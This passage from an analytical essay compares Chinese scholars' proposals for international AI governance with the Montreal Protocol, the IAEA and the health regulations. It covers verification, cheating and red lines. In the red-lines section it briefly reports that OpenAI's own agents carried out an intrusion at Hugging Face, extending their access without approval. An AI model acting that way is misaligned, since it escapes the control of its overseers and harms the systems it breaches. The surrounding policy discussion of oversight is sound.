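In 2026 Lu proposed a binding convention, which would be firmer than the loose network he had described in 2018. It would draw on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The convention would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models and for the transparency of algorithms, and provide for periodic assessment and a fund to support member countries. Lu gives the idea one sentence, so the Protocol is the best guide to how it might work.

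Under the Protocol, governments report every year how much of each controlled chemical their countries make, import and export. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and richer members pay into a fund that covers the added cost of switching to substitutes. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years. Members can then vote to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the result binds everyone without a new treaty to ratify. Such votes would suit AI particularly well, because a compute threshold may be out of date within two years.

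When a country misses its targets, a committee reviews the case and usually offers advice and money first, but members can suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade in the chemicals. The treaty also restricts that trade with countries that haven't joined. Lu doesn't mention trade, but an AI convention with the same restriction might have to deny chips or cloud services to non-members, which would bring back the export controls that Su and Jia object to.

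Large-scale cheating has been detected under the Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used in making insulating foam, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan later helped researchers trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The production was illegal under Chinese law, and the government had not openly defied the treaty. A state can therefore end up in difficulty over cheating it never ordered, and the same could easily happen with AI companies.

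Other countries could discover the problem without entering a factory, because the gas escaped into air they could sample. Training a model in secret releases nothing comparable. If a government let its developers skip their safety reviews, other countries might not find out until somebody misused a model.

Lu's convention would have one advantage here, however, because it concentrates on open-source models, which laboratories anywhere can download and test. If a government had certified that a model couldn't help with nerve agents and a foreign laboratory found that it could, the laboratory could publish its results, much as the atmospheric scientists did. This check would come too late to recall the copies. It would also miss models that a company or an army kept to itself, so it would put most pressure on the most open developers.

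The fund would give poorer countries a reason to join and something to lose if they cheated. It would give no such incentive to the United States or China, which would presumably be paying into it. The ozone treaty also had support from big chemical companies, which could make money from the substitutes. AI developers have no substitute to sell, but Lu is asking them to submit some of their models to review, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

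### Small agreements and red lines

Li Yan doubts that governments can reach a comprehensive agreement in one step. Li proposes that they start with the easiest subjects, working on technology before rules and running trial projects before general adoption, so that "small cooperation" drives "large mechanisms". Early subjects might include a common way of grading risks, techniques for identifying deepfakes, and responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks. A "core governance circle" of countries that already agree would share information, align their standards, test models together and help each other in emergencies. Other countries would join as they saw the results.

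This could produce methods useful to later inspectors. If research institutes in two countries developed a reliable test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, a third country could adopt it cheaply. Any inspectorate that governments later created would then start with a method that several of them already trusted.

Easy cooperation does not always lead to harder cooperation, though. Governments can work together on deepfakes because they give up very little, so success there would not show that they were ready to let foreigners into their leading laboratories. Forming circles of countries that already agree might also put China and the United States in different circles. Gui criticises Washington for building small, exclusive groups on AI, and American officials could make the same criticism of a circle that formed around Beijing.

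Li's red lines ask much more of governments than the small agreements do. They would be mandatory, because Li thinks voluntary pledges are not enough for catastrophic risks. Among other things, Li would prohibit:

- lethal attacks by autonomous weapons without human supervision;
- large, destructive cyberattacks that an AI system carries out by itself;
- the use of AI to design dangerous biological agents or technology for weapons of mass destruction;
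- AI systems that copy or improve themselves, or extend their own access to other systems, without human approval.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 appears to have breached at least the last prohibition, so Li's scheme would have required development to stop immediately. But nobody could have known whose development to stop until OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

A dishonest government would be harder to deal with than a slow company, because Li's proposal gives nobody the authority to overrule a government's denials. The IAEA's Board of Governors can at least find a state in breach over that state's objections, even if the Security Council then does nothing.

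Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi write in the same periodical that Chinese and Western governments may preserve limited safety dialogue and technical cooperation on subjects such as catastrophic risks and verifying models. If so, Li's small agreements are realistic and the red lines are probably a long way off.

Qi suggests learning from public health, where early-warning systems and professional networks connect governments, laboratories, international organisations and companies. He warns that AI governance can't copy these arrangements directly. They are still interesting because health officials have had to deal with governments that hide outbreaks. After China was slow to report SARS in 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which now allow the World Health Organization to consider reports from other sources and ask the country concerned to verify them. An AI body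 with the same right could question a government after a tip from an engineer or a rival company. It could not force an honest answer, but the government would have to make a specific denial, which is easier to disprove.

### What existing organisations can check

Feng and Zhang divide the organisations that already deal with AI into three types: universal bodies, chiefly the UN and its agencies; groups of states such as the OECD, the G7 and the G20; and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They find that these organisations set rules, provide forums, pool resources and supervise.

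Feng and Zhang use "supervision" to mean something looser than the IAEA's work. Their example is the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that adopted its first resolution on AI in 2024 and called for responsible, safe and inclusive systems. The resolution is guidance, and the agency doesn't send inspectors to check whether developers follow it.

The technical bodies come closer to checking compliance. Feng and Zhang report that the IEEE has assessed more than 300 AI projects against its ethical standards. ISO has a standard for how companies should manage their AI systems, and private auditors can certify companies that meet it. But these auditors look mainly at procedures, and the audits are voluntary, so a government hiding a military model would not apply. Feng and Zhang accept that international organisations are weak at carrying out their decisions and that their members'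 interests diverge.

Feng, Xue Shikun and Ma Yiruo had explained some of that divergence in *全球人工智能治理* (roughly, "Global AI governance", 2024). They argue that the United States mainly wants to preserve its power through AI governance, while the EU, Britain and India put safety first and China, Japan and Russia put development first. This classification flatters China, since it shows only the United States as seeking power. They also expect countries' approaches to become fixed quickly, but they report that Britain moved from the development group to the safety group after Rishi Sunak became prime minister.

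If they are even roughly right, an AI agency would have trouble deciding on its purpose. The IAEA partly addressed this problem by offering civilian technology to countries that wanted development and safeguards to countries worried about security. An AI agency might have to make a similar offer before many developing countries would consider letting inspectors in.

### The UN panel and China's proposed organisation

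In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts assess existing research and report on it without telling governments what to do. The dialogue is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. Neither body has inspectors, or the right to enter a data centre or demand a developer's records. Li Yan sees them as a step from ethical appeals towards scientific assessment, risk monitoring and regular consultation. Zheng would use them to draw attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals.

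Both bodies also leave out military AI. Xu Peixi describes this separation as typical of the UN, which holds separate talks on autonomous weapons and civilian AI. This may make each set of talks more manageable, but it would be a serious flaw in an inspectorate meant to catch civilian work being diverted to weapons.

China's government has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang (not the law professor of the same name) announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025, and the government suggested the city as the headquarters. Officials said the organisation would promote cooperation on innovation, help developing countries catch up, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. This resembles much of the IAEA's work to promote nuclear technology, but the proposal included nothing like the IAEA's safeguards. A member that misused AI would violate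 the spirit of the organisation, but it is hard to see what rule it would break or who would detect the misuse.

An organisation that begins by giving help could still gain some power to inspect. The IAEA could inspect projects it supported, and it was already visiting reactors in the early 1960s, before the NPT existed. Gui wants the leading AI countries to supply poorer ones with computing power, hardware, data and training. The suppliers could require recipients, for instance, to log large training runs on the shared chips and let an international body read the logs. A country that cheated would risk losing access to the chips.

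None of the Chinese authors suggests such a condition. Poorer governments might well resent it, because the countries with the most advanced AI would again be inspecting everyone except themselves. The United States and China would supply the computing power, so they would have nothing to lose by cheating unless they also agreed to inspect each other.
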